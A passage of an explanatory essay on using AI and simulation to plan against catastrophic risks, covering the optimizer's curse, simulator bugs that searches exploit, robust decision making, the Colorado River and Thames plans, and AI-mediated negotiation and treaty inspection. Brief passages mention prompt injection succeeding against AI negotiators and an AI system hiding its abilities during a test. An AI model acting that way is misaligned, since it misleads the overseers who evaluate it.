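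Shrinking also fails when the errors are systematic. Suppose a climate model leaves out the time it takes to build machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, and so scores every policy that relies on them 100 points too high. One such policy is worth 60 points but scores 160. Another policy, which doesn't use the machines, is worth 100 and scores 100. Multiplying both scores by a w of 0.8 gives 128 and 80, so the worse policy still ranks first. Running the model more times would remove only random error, which would bring w close to 1 and leave the bias almost unchanged.

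A planner could include the model's possible bias in the spread of errors, but would need to know how large that bias might be. Companies that run many experiments are better placed to judge this. Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, tested a form of shrinkage at Meta and found that it reduced bias more than existing methods did. No government has a comparable record of policies meant to prevent extinction.

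### Searching for the simulator's mistakes

Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. New York's fire analysts used response time as a substitute for deaths and damage, which was reasonable as long as nobody tried too hard to reduce it. An algorithm set to minimise response time might split every crew in half, so that firefighters arrived sooner, but too few of them to put out the fire.

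The optimizer's curse can arise from luck alone, whereas Goodhart's law describes how optimizing a score too hard makes it stop tracking what it was meant to measure. The misinformation score in *PolicySim* is vulnerable to this. It rewards a fall in the number of misinformed users but doesn't count the loss of ordinary posts, so a policy of hiding everyone's posts would score very well.

The cost measure in *GCAM-Gym* is another example. It approximates the revenue from the carbon price as a share of economic output. A price high enough to end all emissions would raise no revenue, so its measured cost would be zero even if it caused a depression. A carbon price of zero also has a measured cost of zero. One algorithm, trained on a simplified stand-in for GCAM, set the price at zero in all 150 of its runs. Warming reached 2.26 degrees, above the study's target of 2 degrees, yet this algorithm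 scored −0.85. Another search method found a policy that met the target in every one of ten trials, but its typical best score was −0.90, worse than the score for having no carbon price.

A search can also benefit from faults in the program itself. One price path in *GCAM-Gym* appeared to bring the temperature in 2060 to −0.66 degrees on the scale used for the 2-degree target, and carbon dioxide to 114 parts per million, far below ice-age levels. Zhang and colleagues traced the result to a routine that was meant to check whether GCAM had solved its equations but also altered the simulation. When they ran the same policy without the routine, the temperature was 1.96 degrees and carbon dioxide was 468 parts per million. They caution that this second version has not been validated either.

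The false reading raised the policy's score. At 1.96 degrees, the policy would have lost about 0.09 points for warming in the last period alone, but at −0.66 degrees it lost none. The best search methods differed by less than 0.2 points in total, so errors of this size could change their ranking. Impossibly cold results from two methods also entered the study's set of best trade-offs between cost and temperature.

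A search keeps whatever scores well, and a bug that makes the world look cold produces very good scores. The algorithms could therefore find the fault without looking for it, and Zhang and colleagues do not claim that they were looking. The whole search has to be run again, because the false readings had already influenced which policies the algorithm tried next, and correcting the winner's score afterwards does not undo that.

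This fault was easy to notice because the answer was absurd. If the fault had lowered the temperature by 0.3 degrees, the policy would have looked like a modest success. Planners can add a rule that rejects impossible results, but an algorithm that searches hard enough may still find errors that produce plausible ones.

### Who chooses the score?

In all these studies, the researchers decided what counted as a good result. Zhang and colleagues gave climate a weight of 40 per cent, cost 30 per cent, and equality and stable electricity prices 15 per cent each. These weights are reasonable for comparing algorithms, but if a government used them to choose policy, one line of a settings file would contain one of its most important political decisions.

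One such decision is how much weight to give the future. Discounting had a large effect on DICE's cost of carbon, and it has an even larger effect on the weight given to distant catastrophes. Eight billion deaths 200 years from now count as about 150 million deaths today at a discount rate of 2 per cent a year, and as about 460,000 at 5 per cent. Economists discount future money partly because they expect later generations to be richer, but that is no reason to discount deaths. A cut-off date has a similar effect. The *GCAM-Gym* score has no discount rate, but it excludes everything after 2060, including warming that earlier emissions have made unavoidable.

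The people who design the score also have to decide how much weight to give extinction. Suppose one policy will certainly save a million lives, and another lowers the chance of extinction by one in 10,000. If only the 8 billion people alive today count, the second policy saves 800,000 lives on average, so the first is better. If 100 billion future people count too, the second saves 10.8 million on average, so it is better. Philosophers disagree about whether to count people who may never exist, and simulations can't resolve that disagreement.

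A large weight on extinction also magnifies the optimizer's curse. Suppose an AI compares 1,000 policies that do nothing about extinction, and its estimates of their effect on the risk have errors with a standard deviation of one in 100,000. The policy that looks best will seem to lower the risk by about 3.2 in 100,000. That looks like 260,000 lives saved if only living people are counted, but 3.5 million if the future people are included, which beats the policy that would certainly have saved a million. This is a reason to demand better evidence about extinction risks, not to conclude that extinction matters less.

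Planners could avoid choosing a weight by treating survival as a limit that no policy may break. But when Strnad and colleagues rewarded their algorithm only for staying within limits, that reward led some runs into a trap. Almost every policy also carries some tiny risk of extinction, so a limit of zero risk would rule out almost all of them.

The choice of score also affects whose losses count. Zheng and colleagues compared the Saez taxes with a simplified version of the American federal system. The Saez taxes always did better on the welfare measure that favours people with low incomes, but the American system often did better on equality multiplied by productivity. In *GCAM-Gym*, the equality term compares emissions per person in five large regions. It does not measure who pays for the policy, and a small country that loses its main industry has little effect on its region's average.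 Officials who adopt a ready-made score accept such choices even if they have not noticed them.

### Treating the winner as a candidate

People are also subject to the optimizer's curse. A committee that picks the most impressive of ten proposals will tend to overrate it. Lobbyists already exploit badly chosen targets, too. When a score is written in code, outsiders can at least find what it leaves out.

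A wider search can find a better policy even though it makes the estimate of that policy's benefit less accurate. Suppose the policies' true benefits have a standard deviation of 1, and the estimates have independent random errors of the same size. The best-looking of 10 policies is then on average about 1.1 better than a typical one, while the best-looking of 1,000 is about 2.3 better. The estimate from the larger search is about 4.6, so it overstates the benefit by more, but the policy still provides about twice the benefit. This holds only for random errors. If a fault in the simulator makes one bad kind of policy look very good, a wider search is more likely to find a policy of that kind.

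The strongest results in these studies are those that people can check without trusting the score. Economists can examine whether a tax on rich buyers lowers the incomes of poor suppliers. Strnad and colleagues' algorithm found paths that the earlier method had missed in the same model, and anyone can confirm this by running the model again.

Planners can put other results through a series of tests. They can rerun the simulations with new random numbers to remove the part of the winner's lead that came from luck in the original runs. They can then check the simulator used for the search against a more detailed one. *Climate Surrogates for Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an AI imitation of a climate model that makes training over 100 times faster, and proposes running the chosen policies' emissions through the original model afterwards. This would reveal errors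 in the imitation, but planners would need a different climate model to find errors in the original.

The policy then has to work with real people. A social network can try a new feed on a small group of users, and a government can pilot a tax in one region, but nobody can run a trial of a nuclear war or an ice sheet collapse. Officials can still test parts of a plan, such as whether a hotline works when both sides are under pressure, or whether a vaccine stockpile reaches remote hospitals within a week. If the best-scoring plan fails one of these tests, its high score is not a reason to keep it.

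## Can a plan allow for what nobody has thought of?

Even a high score in a simulator shows only how a policy handles events that the simulator can produce. Planners can't list everything that might happen, but they can make a plan depend less on which events they list. How well this works depends on what kind of ignorance they face.

A casino owner doesn't know where the roulette ball will land but knows the odds, and can set the payouts so that the casino nearly always profits over a year. Economists call this risk. Under deep uncertainty there are no agreed odds, but planners can name the possibilities, such as a drier American West in 2050. An unknown unknown is a possibility nobody has thought of, so no model in use includes it. The hole in the ozone layer was one until scientists reported it in 1985, because they had not thought of the reactions on polar clouds that cause it.

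Many threats that surprise planners are already known to someone else. A virologist, for example, may have worried for years about something that no finance minister has heard of.

### Choosing by regret

When nobody can agree on the odds, a planner can compare policies by regret. A policy's regret in a scenario is how much worse it does than the best available policy for that scenario. For example, a government preparing for pandemics could do very little (policy A), stockpile influenza vaccine (policy B), or pay for laboratories, factories and staff that could respond to any disease (policy C). The table shows total losses in billions of dollars, including the cost of the policy.

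| | No pandemic | Mild influenza | Severe influenza | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 40 | 100 | 55 |
| B | 20 | 30 | 45 | 10 |
| C | 50 | 50 | 50 | 40 |

In severe influenza, A loses 100 and B loses 45, so A's regret is 55. B's largest regret is 10, which occurs when no pandemic comes and the vaccine is wasted. A government that wants to keep its largest regret small would choose B.

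Suppose the comparison also included a scenario that nobody had listed, a new virus against which influenza vaccine is useless. A loses 100, B loses 120 because officials relied on the stockpile and reacted late, and C loses 60. The largest regrets become 55, 60 and 40, so C is now the best choice, although it was best in none of the first three scenarios. Planners can see this advantage only after somebody has thought of the new virus. Until then B looks best, and nothing in the table shows that it is fragile.

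The rule also ignores likelihood, so the new virus would change the choice even if its chance were one in a million. If the other three scenarios are equally likely, C has lower average losses than B only when the chance of the new virus is above about 23 per cent.

### Searching for the scenarios in which a plan fails

In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) built regret into a procedure called robust decision making. A planner proposes a policy, runs it through thousands of scenarios, looks for those in which it fails, and revises it. The aim is a robust policy, one that does acceptably across many scenarios even if it is best in none.

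The three RAND researchers demonstrated this on the problem of how to combine economic growth with a healthy environment over the 21st century. Their model divided the world into a rich North and a poor South. Each scenario combined assumptions about growth, the cost of cutting pollution, how much pollution the environment could absorb, and how future governments would react.

They found that no policy with a fixed level of effort was robust, so they tried a strict emissions target for both regions. A computer search found the target's worst scenario, in which cutting pollution in the South cost about ten times as much as in the past and meeting the target wrecked the region's economy. They then added a "safety valve", which relaxed the target whenever meeting it would cost a region more than 1 per cent of its output. This policy did much better but still had high regret in 51 of 2,278 scenarios.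 In the worst one, pollution grew unchecked and repeated epidemics devastated the South.

Lempert and colleagues brought in probability only at this point. They calculated that the safety valve was the better choice unless the 51 bad scenarios had a combined probability of at least roughly 18 per cent, which would make each of them nearly ten times as likely as each of the others. If all the scenarios were equally likely, the combined probability would be 2 per cent. A minister has to judge only whether the bad scenarios are likely enough to reach that threshold, whereas conventional analysis starts by asking experts for dozens of probabilities.

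The team also asked RAND experts to suggest surprises that might defeat the policy. They suggested a technological leap, a global epidemic that doubled death rates from 2030 to 2050, and later generations who live in a virtual world and care nothing for anything familiar to us. The researchers had to change the model's equations to include these. The safety valve still looked robust, although the technological leap lowered the critical odds from about ten times to five. Lempert and colleagues concede that with more time, or bigger changes to the model, the experts could have found surprises that cast doubt on the policy.

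A model must also be able to simulate the disaster that planners want to prevent. Lempert and colleagues considered a far more detailed model called International Futures, but its equations assumed that markets would keep working throughout the century. It could not simulate a general breakdown of markets and institutions under any policy, so it could not show which policies would prevent one.

### Sharing the Colorado River

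The Colorado River supplies about 40 million people, and the current rules for sharing its water in a drought expire at the end of 2026. The Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the main dams, used the same family of methods to compare possible replacements. It ran each option through 1,200 scenarios up to 2060, combining 400 possible sequences of river flow with three starting levels for the reservoirs (*DMDU Overview and Approach*, 2026). It then counted the share of scenarios in which each option met a goal, such as keeping Lake Powell above 3,500 feet in every month, which is ten feet above the level at which the turbines in its dam can no longer run.

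A machine-learning algorithm then looked for the conditions that made each option fail. One option would probably let the lake fall below 3,500 feet if the driest ten years averaged less than 11.9 million acre-feet of water a year (an acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres). The worst decade on record, 2012 to 2021, averaged 11.8 million. Officials could therefore see that this option would probably fail if the recent drought recurred, without having to agree on how likely another such drought was.

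The work changed which options officials considered. The bureau put a version of the tool on a public website, where 791 people had registered by November 2025 and users had designed 356 strategies. The bureau says the site played a major role in shaping one of the options in the draft study.

The analysis could show how each option would affect the reservoirs, but not which state should give up its water, and it did not bring the states to an agreement. They missed a federal deadline in February, and in August the Interior Department imposed a ten-year framework, with detailed rules to be rewritten about every two years. Under the framework, Arizona, California and Nevada could lose up to 3 million acre-feet a year, two-fifths of their usual 7.5 million, while the four upstream states have only voluntary targets. Arizona was widely expected to sue, according to KANW's *Feds to impose new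 cuts on lower Colorado River states* (2026). The U.S. Department of the Interior's *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations* (2026) reported that both main reservoirs had just reached record lows. In very dry conditions, even unprecedented cuts may not stabilise them, according to the Bureau of Reclamation's final study, *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026).

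Scoring options by the number of scenarios in which they work also introduces an unnoticed assumption about how likely each scenario is. Suppose one set of rules works in 95 per cent of wet scenarios and 30 per cent of dry ones, and another works in 70 and 50 per cent. If half the scenarios are dry, the first set scores 62.5 per cent and the second 60. If four-fifths are dry, the first scores 43 per cent and the second 54. The mix of wet and dry scenarios can therefore change which set scores higher. A finding such as "this option fails if the driest decade is below 11.9 million" depends much less on the mix, and is probably more useful to an official than the ranking.

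### Changing course on a signal

The Colorado framework requires officials to consult on further action when forecasts put Lake Powell below 3,500 feet. Planners call such a trigger a signpost. Adaptive pathways are plans built around signposts. Planners work out several possible sequences of action, start with steps that keep later options open, and decide in advance which measurements would make them speed up or switch to another sequence.

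Thames Estuary 2100, London's plan for flooding from the sea, takes this approach for the rest of the century. It protects about 1.4 million people and £321 billion of residential property. According to the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*, the agency checks the plan's indicators every five years and revises the plan every ten. The University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade* (2021) lists ten indicators, from sea level and river flows to people and property.

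The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* reports that the first full revision, in 2023, brought several deadlines forward. London now has to raise the defences upstream of the Thames Barrier by 2050 instead of 2065, and the deadline for deciding how to replace or upgrade the barrier moved from 2050 to 2040. The agency had originally favoured two options for the barrier, but in 2023 it kept all the options open because their costs and benefits had become much closer.

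Climate London's *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023) says sea levels were rising about as fast as the original plan had assumed, so the 2070 target for having the new arrangement working did not need to change. But operators were closing the barrier more often, which suggested raising the upstream defences sooner. The IET's *Funding gap in crucial plan to protect London from flooding* instead attributes the earlier date for raising the defences to new climate models. If Climate London is right, a plan that tracked only sea level would have missed the problem. The IET also puts the cost of the plan at £16 billion and reports a shortage of funds, so even when a signpost shows that it is time to build, the money may not be available.

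The method suits slow threats. London has allowed 30 years between choosing an option for the barrier and having it in operation, and the sea rises slowly enough to give that much warning. But if infections in an epidemic double every four days, they grow about 33,000-fold in the 60 days a country might take to make and distribute masks. The signpost for a fast threat therefore has to trigger a response that already exists.

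General signposts can help with threats nobody has thought of, although nobody can set specific ones for them. For example, a rise in unexplained deaths may reveal a new disease before anyone has identified the virus, and a government can decide beforehand how it will respond to such a rise.

### What AI adds

AI makes these methods cheaper. QUT's *Outsmarting uncertainty* reports that AI assistance made it possible to write eight scenarios instead of the usual four, at about 60 per cent lower cost. These are the university's own figures, and eight scenarios is still a small number.

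The larger saving may come from using AI to build models. In *Generative AI-assisted Participatory Modeling in Socio-Environmental Planning under Deep Uncertainty*, Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT turn plain descriptions of two invented problems into working programs. In one, a town pollutes a lake that is permanently spoiled if pollution passes a threshold. ChatGPT at first treated the threshold as a fixed constant. Its program then calculated the threshold wrongly and used a faulty formula for the natural inflow of pollution. ChatGPT fixed each mistake once the researchers pointed it out.

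The other problem concerned a wind-power company bidding in an electricity market. ChatGPT needed fewer than one correction on average to specify the model properly when the researchers described the market fully, but 4.5 when they described it only briefly, mainly because it left out things they had not mentioned, such as the penalty for failing to deliver promised power. The researchers noticed the gaps because they had a complete description to compare with, which planners facing a new threat wouldn't have.

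AI can also help people find weaknesses in a plan. In *WhatIf*, Li, Shirado and colleagues (2026) simulated a university graduation ceremony with 12,278 LLM agents. Five emergency planners could move exits, rewrite announcements or add a fire while the simulation ran, then ask an agent why it had gone the wrong way. They found weaknesses they had not recognised before, often because an agent misread an instruction they had thought was clear. These misreadings don't show how a real crowd would behave, but they are still a good reason to rewrite an ambiguous announcement.

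Policy search can be reversed in the same way, so that an algorithm looks for the scenario in which a plan does worst. The algorithm will still exploit faults in the model. The worst scenario for the safety valve, for example, depended on future leaders in the South who cared nothing about human health. But a fault that would give false reassurance in a search for the best policy usually causes only a false alarm in a search for the worst scenario, and people can examine and reject a false alarm.

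### Would AI have thought of it?

Running more scenarios can reveal unexpected combinations of the factors in a model, but not a factor that the model leaves out. If a model has 20 uncertain factors with three settings each, there are about 3.5 billion combinations. A computer can sample far more of them than a committee could, and may find a dangerous one that no one had considered, but every combination is limited to those 20 factors.

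An LLM might suggest something the planners haven't thought of, because it has learned from the writings of virologists, hydrologists and many others whom the planners never meet. This should help most with surprises that somebody already knows about. When researchers compared LLM agents with people at foreseeing the consequences of new uses of AI, the agents named more society-wide effects. Human experts named fewer risks, but ones that people judged more likely. Corporate foresight staff have found that AI makes them less likely to forget something but makes it harder to decide what matters.

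It is less clear that AI can produce ideas nobody has written down. Many of the foresight experts surveyed by the World Economic Forum objected that AI draws on existing knowledge. This objection isn't decisive, because human committees also draw on existing knowledge and AI has found new mathematics. But planners can't check whether a scenario is far-sighted or silly the way mathematicians can check a mathematical idea. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) found that language models' predictions do not reliably distinguish impossible events from merely improbable ones. Some of the models it tested were very small, so the result may not apply to today's best systems. If it does, an AI told to delete absurd scenarios might also delete important ones.

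There seems to be no published test of whether AI-generated scenarios include real surprises. Researchers could run one with an LLM trained only on old texts, like the one proposed for testing long-range forecasts. They would ask it for 100 scenarios, then have judges compare these with what happened and with scenarios people wrote at the time, without knowing which came from the LLM. The number of scenarios must be limited, because a list of a million would mention almost everything and be useless for planning.

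### Testing rules for AI

Some writers on AI safety want to apply robust decision making to AI policy. They propose a shared model of governments, companies and the supply of computer chips. Think tanks could run it through tens of thousands of scenarios, such as a blockade of Taiwan, to find the conditions in which their policy proposals fail, and then prepare alternatives. Nobody seems to have built such a model yet.

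The method could be useful here even with a simple model. Suppose a law requires a licence to train any AI system that uses more than a set amount of computing power. In scenarios where training becomes three times as efficient every year, after three years a company could build an equally dangerous system with a twenty-seventh of the computing power, and it would no longer need a licence. The drafters could then lower the threshold each year, or base the licence on tests of what a system can do. They would still have to search for ways the new version could fail, such as a system hiding its abilities during a test.

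Signposts are harder to use for AI than for rivers. Anyone can measure the water level in Lake Powell, but a company may keep its most capable system secret for months, and outsiders may have little time left to act once they learn of it. Think tanks that relied on a shared model would also share its errors, whereas their separate guesses today at least contain different ones.

### Preparing for effects instead of causes

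A government can also prepare without predicting what will happen. A volcanic eruption, a nuclear war and a new crop disease have different causes, but all could leave people without food. A food reserve would help in each case, and in some that nobody has thought of.

Such reserves are expensive. One person needs roughly 220 kilograms of grain a year to live on. At $250 a tonne, a year's supply for 8 billion people would cost about $440 billion before storage, and would take more than half of the world's annual harvest. A three-month reserve would cost about $110 billion. Stocks also spoil, so the owner has to keep replacing them. And if companies know that the government holds a reserve, they may reduce their own, as in the earlier example of hospitals and masks.

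Redundancy means having more than one way to do something essential, such as a second communications network or a duplicate seed collection. In 2015 researchers withdrew seeds from a vault in the Norwegian Arctic because war had cut them off from their main collection in Syria. The backup was useful because the two collections were far apart and did not depend on the same government. The drawback is that a second system looks wasteful in most years.

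A refuge would keep a small group alive while a catastrophe killed everyone else. If 1,000 people lived in one at $200,000 each per year, it would cost $200 million a year, which is cheap for a government. But some of them would have to be inside at all times, because the catastrophe might come without warning, and the refuge would not protect the billions of people outside.

General capacity to respond includes spare hospital staff, laboratories that can work on an unfamiliar virus, and officials with the authority to spend money quickly. It depends least on a correct list, but planners can easily leave it out of their models. In the safety valve's worst scenario, every policy in the RAND model led to a bad outcome. Lempert and colleagues suggested that better public health, education, environmental monitoring and government might have helped, but their model could not represent these improvements.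 If they had chosen a policy by score alone, they would never have considered them.

### Is "prepare for anything" a plan?

Critics can fairly object that preparing for everything doesn't help institutions decide what to prepare for first. Some imaginable disaster would justify almost any purchase, but money spent on a food reserve can't also go to vaccine research. The same objection applies to robust decision making. Every policy fails in some scenario, so adding enough strange scenarios can make any plan look fragile.

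Planners can compare general preparations with specific ones even when some threats are unknown. Suppose a government has listed three threats that are equally likely and equally destructive. For the same price, it can buy a specific defence that prevents 80 per cent of the damage from one of them, or a general reserve that prevents 20 per cent of the damage from any disaster. If only the listed threats are counted, the defence is better, because the reserve's 20 per cent from each of the three adds up to only 60 per cent of the damage from one. But if the unlisted threats together are as serious as two of the listed ones, the reserve's total rises to 100 per cent, and the reserve is better.

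The reserve is the better purchase when the unlisted threats together pose more danger than one listed threat, that is, when they make up more than a quarter of the total danger. A government can roughly estimate that share by checking how many disasters of the past 50 years were missing from the official lists drawn up beforehand. None of those disasters was existential, so the record shows more about how often planners are surprised than about how bad the next surprise could be.

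General preparations also protect against some of the worst threats better than others. Food stores and a refuge could save humanity in a volcanic winter, because the danger fades and the survivors can rebuild. They would be much less useful against a hostile AI system that was still active and could search for the refuge. Protection against that threat has to come mostly from preventing it, which requires someone to have thought of it first.

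## Could AI coordinate a response that human organisations cannot?

Preventing a catastrophe often requires many governments to act together. A country that restrains its own AI laboratories gains little if its rivals carry on, and vaccinating one country does not stop a virus from spreading in the next. Agreements to act together can fail because there are too many parties and possible terms for negotiators to consider, or because each party hides what it would accept. They can also fail because the parties like a deal but do not trust one another to keep it, or because their interests conflict so much that no deal would leave all of them better off.

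AI looks most promising where coordination is difficult because there are many parties or they distrust each other. Where their interests conflict, AI may find compromises that people have missed, but it can't make a government want to compromise.

### More possible deals than people can examine

The 193 members of the United Nations form 18,528 pairs, so a mediator who spent an hour with each pair would need about nine working years. A treaty with ten clauses, each of which could take five forms, has almost 10 million possible versions. Negotiators cope by forming blocs and settling one clause at a time, which can miss good trades between clauses. Suppose one country values getting its way on laboratory inspections at 10 points and on vaccine supplies at 3, and another country values them the other way round. Each gets 6.5 points if they split the difference on both clauses, but 10 if each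 wins the clause it cares about more.

Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes how AI delegates could look for such trades. Each delegate reads its government's documents and asks officials about any unclear priorities. The delegates then negotiate through a neutral AI mediator, which receives confidential information from all of them and searches for packages that every side would rate highly. Each delegate takes the best package back to its officials and explains what they would have to give up to get more. If the officials object, the delegate revises its understanding of what they want and the search continues.

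In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) tested a much simpler version on 243 people in groups of three. The players traded coloured chips that were worth a different amount to each of them, and they knew only their own values. Everyone played three games and got a different kind of help from the same LLM in each. An adviser suggested moves, a coach commented on the player's own plan, and a delegate moved on the player's behalf. Players could always decline the help. Earlier groups without AI had achieved 54 per cent of the largest possible joint gain. Access to the delegate raised this by about 8 percentage points, the coach by less than 3 and the adviser by less than 1.

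Zhu and colleagues call the delegate's effect significant in their abstract, but it is not significant after correcting for the fact that they tested three kinds of help (the p-value rises from 0.033 to 0.10). The LLM also took about 10 seconds of each 60-second turn, which left players little time to study its advice. Zhu and colleagues think the adviser and coach achieved less because people changed or ignored good suggestions, often in favour of cautious swaps that looked fair. Yet 44 per cent of players said they would choose the adviser next time, and only 19 per cent the delegate. Governments would surely insist on approving a treaty themselves, so they would keep the human decision that seems to have reduced the gains.

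In a larger competition, 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for AI negotiators, which then held about 120,000 negotiations over furniture, rents and jobs. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, found that agents with warm instructions reached more deals, while those with dominant instructions got better terms in the deals they reached. Prompt injection (slipping commands into a message to manipulate the LLM that reads it) was also effective. An AI treaty delegate would need to resist prompt injection. It would also need to be willing to make concessions, which the AI leaders in the nuclear wargames were not.

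### What each side would really accept

Suppose one country would close a weapons laboratory for at least $60 million, and another would pay up to $80 million to see it closed. Any price in between would suit both. But the first has a reason to demand $90 million and the second has a reason to offer only $50 million, so the talks may collapse.

A cleverer mediator can't fully solve this. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when each side knows only its own limit and either limit could be the higher, no voluntary procedure can secure every worthwhile deal without an outside subsidy. In the standard example, each limit is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100. The best procedure then produces a deal only when the buyer's limit is at least 25 above the seller's, and it captures about 84 per cent of the possible gains. If those figures were millions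 of dollars, the laboratory would stay open. Forethought accepts that a party would sometimes gain by misleading even a neutral AI mediator.

The theorem assumes that nobody can check what the parties say about their limits. An AI might be able to check if governments let it read their internal papers, but they would need to know that it would not remember them. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) uses game theory to show how a reliable ability to forget could help someone sell a secret. The seller has to reveal the secret to prove its value, but a buyer who has seen it no longer needs to pay. An AI agent could inspect it for the buyer, and the agent's hardware could ensure that it deleted the secret if they made no deal. No human negotiator can credibly promise to forget. However, a government could prepare false papers for the AI to read, and a divided cabinet may not know its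 own limit.

### An inspector that reports only the verdict

Even a treaty that everyone wants can fail if each party expects the others to cheat. Human inspectors reduce that fear, but they also see information unrelated to the treaty. For example, to check that a laboratory has not trained an AI system above an agreed size, an inspector might have to examine records that reveal commercial and military secrets.

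An AI inspector could in principle check one government's records without revealing its secrets to the other. The two governments first agree on a program and on the question it will answer. They run it in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a chip that the computer's owner cannot read or alter. The chip calculates a short fingerprint of the program, then uses a secret key built into the hardware to sign both the fingerprint and a random number that the other government has just chosen. The fingerprint shows that the agreed program is running, and the random number shows that the signature is not a copy of an old one. The inspected government then sends its encrypted records to the program. An AI model examines them, a filter removes anything secret from its answer, and only the verdict comes out. The program then deletes the records.

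Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, built a prototype of the sealed part of this process. It answered questions about private documents, compared several parties' private lists and searched a private database. It performed almost as well as an unprotected model and leaked a negligible amount of information. Everyone involved has to trust the chip's maker, and China may not regard a chip designed in California as neutral. Duddu and He also did not consider attacks that infer secrets from signs such as the chip's timing.

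The British government's AI Safety Institute and Anthropic have tested a similar arrangement, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025). It is designed to hide a company's model from the government and the government's biology questions from the company. The test took less than two hours, but it used public questions and GPT-2, an old public model, so neither side had real secrets to protect.

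An AI inspector can also check only the evidence it is given. A government could submit perfect records from one data centre and hide another. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes six largely independent kinds of check on large AI projects: security features in the chips, devices that tap the data passing between chips, sensors such as power meters, protection for whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and espionage. Each could in principle verify compliance by itself if states built it fully. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the chip features and the tapping devices until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower schemes and interviews are closest to ready, although nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state.

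For nuclear weapons, much of the evidence is visible from space. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026, and Russia opposes intrusive inspections. Morić and Korda (2025), in *Inspections without Inspectors*, propose keeping the treaty's limits and checking them by satellite. Each country would open its missile silos at agreed times as satellites passed over, and AI would help identify and count bombers. The precedent is SALT II, an unratified treaty that both countries observed until 1986 and checked mainly by satellites and other intelligence. Satellites could count the warheads on an exposed missile but could not tell real ones from decoys, so they would establish only an upper limit.

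If an AI inspector reports only a verdict, a laboratory that it wrongly accuses may have to clear its name by revealing the records that the system was meant to protect. Suppose the inspector checks 10,000 training runs a year, one of which breaks the rules, and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. It will flag about 100 runs that followed the rules.

Better AI could make agreement harder. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that a system able to spot a forbidden training run in a stream of data can also work out other things from the same data, such as how quickly a country could mobilise its computers for war. A country that fears this shares less data. Its rival then becomes less sure that the country is complying and demands more access, which makes the country more afraid. Daley wants technical bodies to measure how much each kind of check reveals beyond whether a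 country is complying, but expects this only to slow the cycle.

### Statements that a divided group can accept

Groups often need a text to discuss before they can bargain over terms. The best-known AI mediator is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who saw reasoned discussion as the route to agreement. Each person in a small group writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One LLM drafts statements that the group might accept, for instance 32 of them. A second model uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the drafts. The system uses these predictions to hold a simulated election and shows the group the winner. People then criticise the winning statement, and the system drafts new statements and holds another election.

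The method of counting votes favours compromise. Suppose nine people rank drafts A, B and C. Four prefer A, then B, then C. Three prefer C, then B, then A. Two prefer B, then C, then A. Draft A has the most first choices and B the fewest. But five of the nine prefer B to A, and six prefer B to C, so B wins.

The original study, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), had 5,734 participants, who preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. The preference was modest, at just over 56 per cent according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), where 50 per cent would mean no preference. The AI also took seconds where people took minutes. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, add that groups were less divided afterwards. The first statements reflected majority and minority views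 roughly in proportion to their numbers, while the revised ones gave minorities extra weight.

These groups were discussing British public questions, and nobody had to act on the result. Diplomats have instructions from home. A statement can also win wide support by being vague. If a climate text promises "appropriate reductions", every government can sign it without having to change its plans. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* also reports the scholar Volpe's objection that a system built to maximise agreement may work against deliberation, in which people are supposed to think for themselves.

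Deliberation is also hard to scale. An AI can read a million opinions, but people still have to write them, read the drafts and come back to comment. *Habermolt* (2026) addresses this by having AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. That would save time but might lose one of the main benefits of deliberation, since people who take no part in a discussion have less reason to change their minds.

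### When everyone gains from cheating

Many of the hardest cases resemble the Prisoner's Dilemma, with every party tempted to cheat. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced GovSim, a test in which LLM agents face this temptation over fishing, grazing or pollution. In the fishing version, each agent decides every month how much to catch from a shared lake, and the agents can talk between catches.

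Suppose the lake holds 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever remains each month doubles, up to that limit. Five agents can safely catch 10 tonnes each forever. If each tries to catch 12, the stock falls to 80 tonnes after the first month and 40 after the second, and the agents take all of it in the third. Most of the models tested in 2024 destroyed the resource, and even the best sustained it in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) suggests that the agents may have failed to foresee the long-term effects of their actions. In the original study, agents did better when prompted to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did.

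A successor, *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), uses newer models in teams of three or five and varies how the agents relate to one another. Governments would not all have the same AI, but every team here consists of copies of a single model, so the experiment can't show what happens when a strong agent shares a lake with weak ones.

RICE-N applies the same idea to climate talks. It builds on RICE, a version of the DICE model that divides the world into regions. *AI for Global Climate Cooperation* (2022) turns each region into an agent that learns by trial and error. In each five-year step, the regions negotiate, then decide how to run their economies under whatever they have agreed. Researchers can change the negotiation rules and rerun the simulated century. Under one set of rules, regions make deals in pairs. Another set is based on a climate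 club, whose members promise to cut emissions and penalise imports from countries that don't. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports that these rules led to materially different climates and economies, although the regions started out the same.

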